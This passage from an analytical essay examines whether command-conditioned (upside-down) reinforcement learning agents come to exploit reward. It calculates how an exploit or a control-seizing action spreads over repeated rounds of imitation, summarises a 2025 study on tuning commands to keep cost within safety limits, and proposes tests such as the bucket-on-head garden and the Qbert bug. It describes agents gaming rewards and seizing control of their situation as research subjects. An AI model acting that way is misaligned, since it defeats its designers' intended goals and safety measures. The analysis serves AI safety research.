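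A fixed threshold does better. Suppose 5% of the first 10,000 episodes earned at least 125, and the command stays "at least 125". The exploit again makes up 1 of the 500 qualifying episodes, or 0.2%. If the agent can reliably repeat all 500, every episode in the next round qualifies and the exploit makes up 20 of 10,000, so its share stays at 0.2%. The drawback, which is also the purpose of a satisficer, is that nothing pushes the agent to improve once it reaches 125.

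Even this result depends on the ordinary strategies being as reliable as the exploit. If they reach 125 in only 90% of attempts while the exploit always does, the odds of using the exploit grow by a ninth in each round, and it accounts for half of the agent's behavior after about 59 rounds. The convergence results for success conditioning imply that in the long run the agent still maximizes its chance of passing the threshold.

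Real training could be slower or faster than these calculations suggest. A network may fail to learn a behavior that appears in only 1 of 500 examples. But the commenter noted that a model trained on text could learn about an exploit by reading, the way a player can read about a hidden room in an Atari game, and might then use it much more often from the start. If 1% of the first 10,000 episodes used the exploit, one replacement would be enough for it to take over. The author also conceded that bad behavior may differ only slightly from good behavior, in which case it could appear suddenly.

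### Commands for an exact return

The commenter suggested that a command such as "earn exactly 100 points" might favor gaining control, even though it gives an agent no reason to earn a million. Ordinary behavior may end up a little above or below the target, but an agent that had seized complete control of its situation could throw away surplus reward and finish on exactly 100 every time.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the behavior policy takes the controlling action once in 1,000 attempts and that this action always hits the target, while ordinary actions hit it 5% of the time. The share of the controlling action among the attempts that hit the target is

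0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

One round of imitation therefore raises the action's share of the agent's behavior from 0.1% to about 2%. If the agent gathers new data under the same command and repeats the procedure exactly, the share rises to about 29%, 89% and then 99% in successive rounds. The author was right that training a policy once does not make the commanded return as likely as possible, but repeating the training with the same command moves the policy toward that maximum.

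A broader command reduces the effect. If the command were "at least 100" and ordinary actions met it half the time, one round would raise the controlling action only to 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that ordinary strategies stay unreliable. An agent that updates its command after every reward can correct its course, and if it learns to hit 100 reliably by ordinary means, the controlling action loses its advantage. The 2019 LunarLander agent's returns rose in line with its commands, which suggests that some agents can steer at least roughly. An agent also has to find the controlling action before it can imitate it, which is unlikely if it learns only from careful people but more likely if it explores.

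### Choosing commands to keep an agent safe

In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues use commands to control safety, without assuming that the agent won't seek high reward. Their policy takes one target for reward and another for a separate safety cost, which must stay below a limit on average. They train it on a fixed set of recorded episodes, using a version of the Decision Transformer, and never retrain it on its own attempts.

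Practitioners usually command the highest recorded reward and set the cost target to the limit. Wachi and colleagues found that the actual cost often differs from the target, so some agents exceed the limit and others stay further below it than necessary. They prove that the error changes smoothly with the command, apart from small terms, if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover the commanded outcome and the network fits well. Trying one command therefore gives information about similar ones.

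Their method starts with a command that is known to be safe, such as one with low targets, and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy under the command and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Update a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function from a few measurements and says how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Choose the next command from those whose cost would stay below the limit even on a pessimistic estimate.

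The method first tries the commands with the most uncertain costs, to learn how far the safe set extends, and then looks for the highest reward within that set. With 100 candidate commands and a 5% allowed chance of ever exceeding the cost limit, a command's estimated cost at the tenth trial has to be about five standard deviations below the limit, which is a large margin.

Wachi and colleagues compared this with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. It was the only method whose average cost stayed below the limit on every task. The most informative comparison is with the same type of network given the usual commands. The table shows cost as a multiple of the limit, so values above 1 are unsafe.

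| Task | Usual commands: reward | Usual commands: cost | Tuned commands: reward | Tuned commands: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot moving in a circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Tuning made the two unsafe agents safe with only a small loss of reward, and let an overcautious one earn more. This is good evidence that people can use commands to adjust an agent's behavior after training. It isn't evidence for an agent that doesn't maximize, because the tuning looks for the highest reward within the limit. But it searches over only two numbers, instead of all the weights of a network, so it can find only behavior that the trained policy already produces under some command. It is therefore unlikely to find an exploit that is missing from the recordings.

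The guarantee covers the average cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit. The researchers also warn that a few unsafe deployments may still occur if the statistical model is inaccurate. The guarantee covers only what the safety cost measures. If the designers forgot to include broken vases in that cost, no choice of commands would make the method avoid them.

### The comparison nobody has reported

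None of these works experimentally compares reward-seeking in commanded agents and in agents trained to maximize reward. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The experiments on upside-down reinforcement learning and its successors measured returns, success rates and how closely agents followed commands, which don't show why an agent behaves as it does.

The 2022 post proposed several tests but reported no results. One uses a small simulated garden in which the agent should water tomatoes but can score just as well by putting a bucket on its head. Researchers would train agents on good human demonstrations, let them keep learning from their own attempts, and measure how long the bucket trick takes to appear and how quickly it spreads. Another test would check whether agents discover a bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. A commenter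 suggested adding artificial exploits to the dungeon game NetHack. The post also proposed comparing the commanded agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with training that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. The second comparison matters because the penalty could provide much of the same safety without commands.

Højmark and colleagues' method would allow a more direct test on language models. Researchers could train one model to maximize a grader's score and another to imitate its own relabeled attempts, then give copies of both the contrasting documents. Imitation doesn't obviously prevent reward-seeking, because the training treats an attempt that passed after the model reasoned about its grader the same as an honest one. The two models would need similar abilities, since a weaker agent may use fewer exploits only because it can't find them. If the calculations above are roughly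 right, the result should also depend on the command. A model that always aims for a top percentile of its latest scores should resemble the reward maximizer after a few rounds, while one with a fixed, easily met target should change much more slowly.
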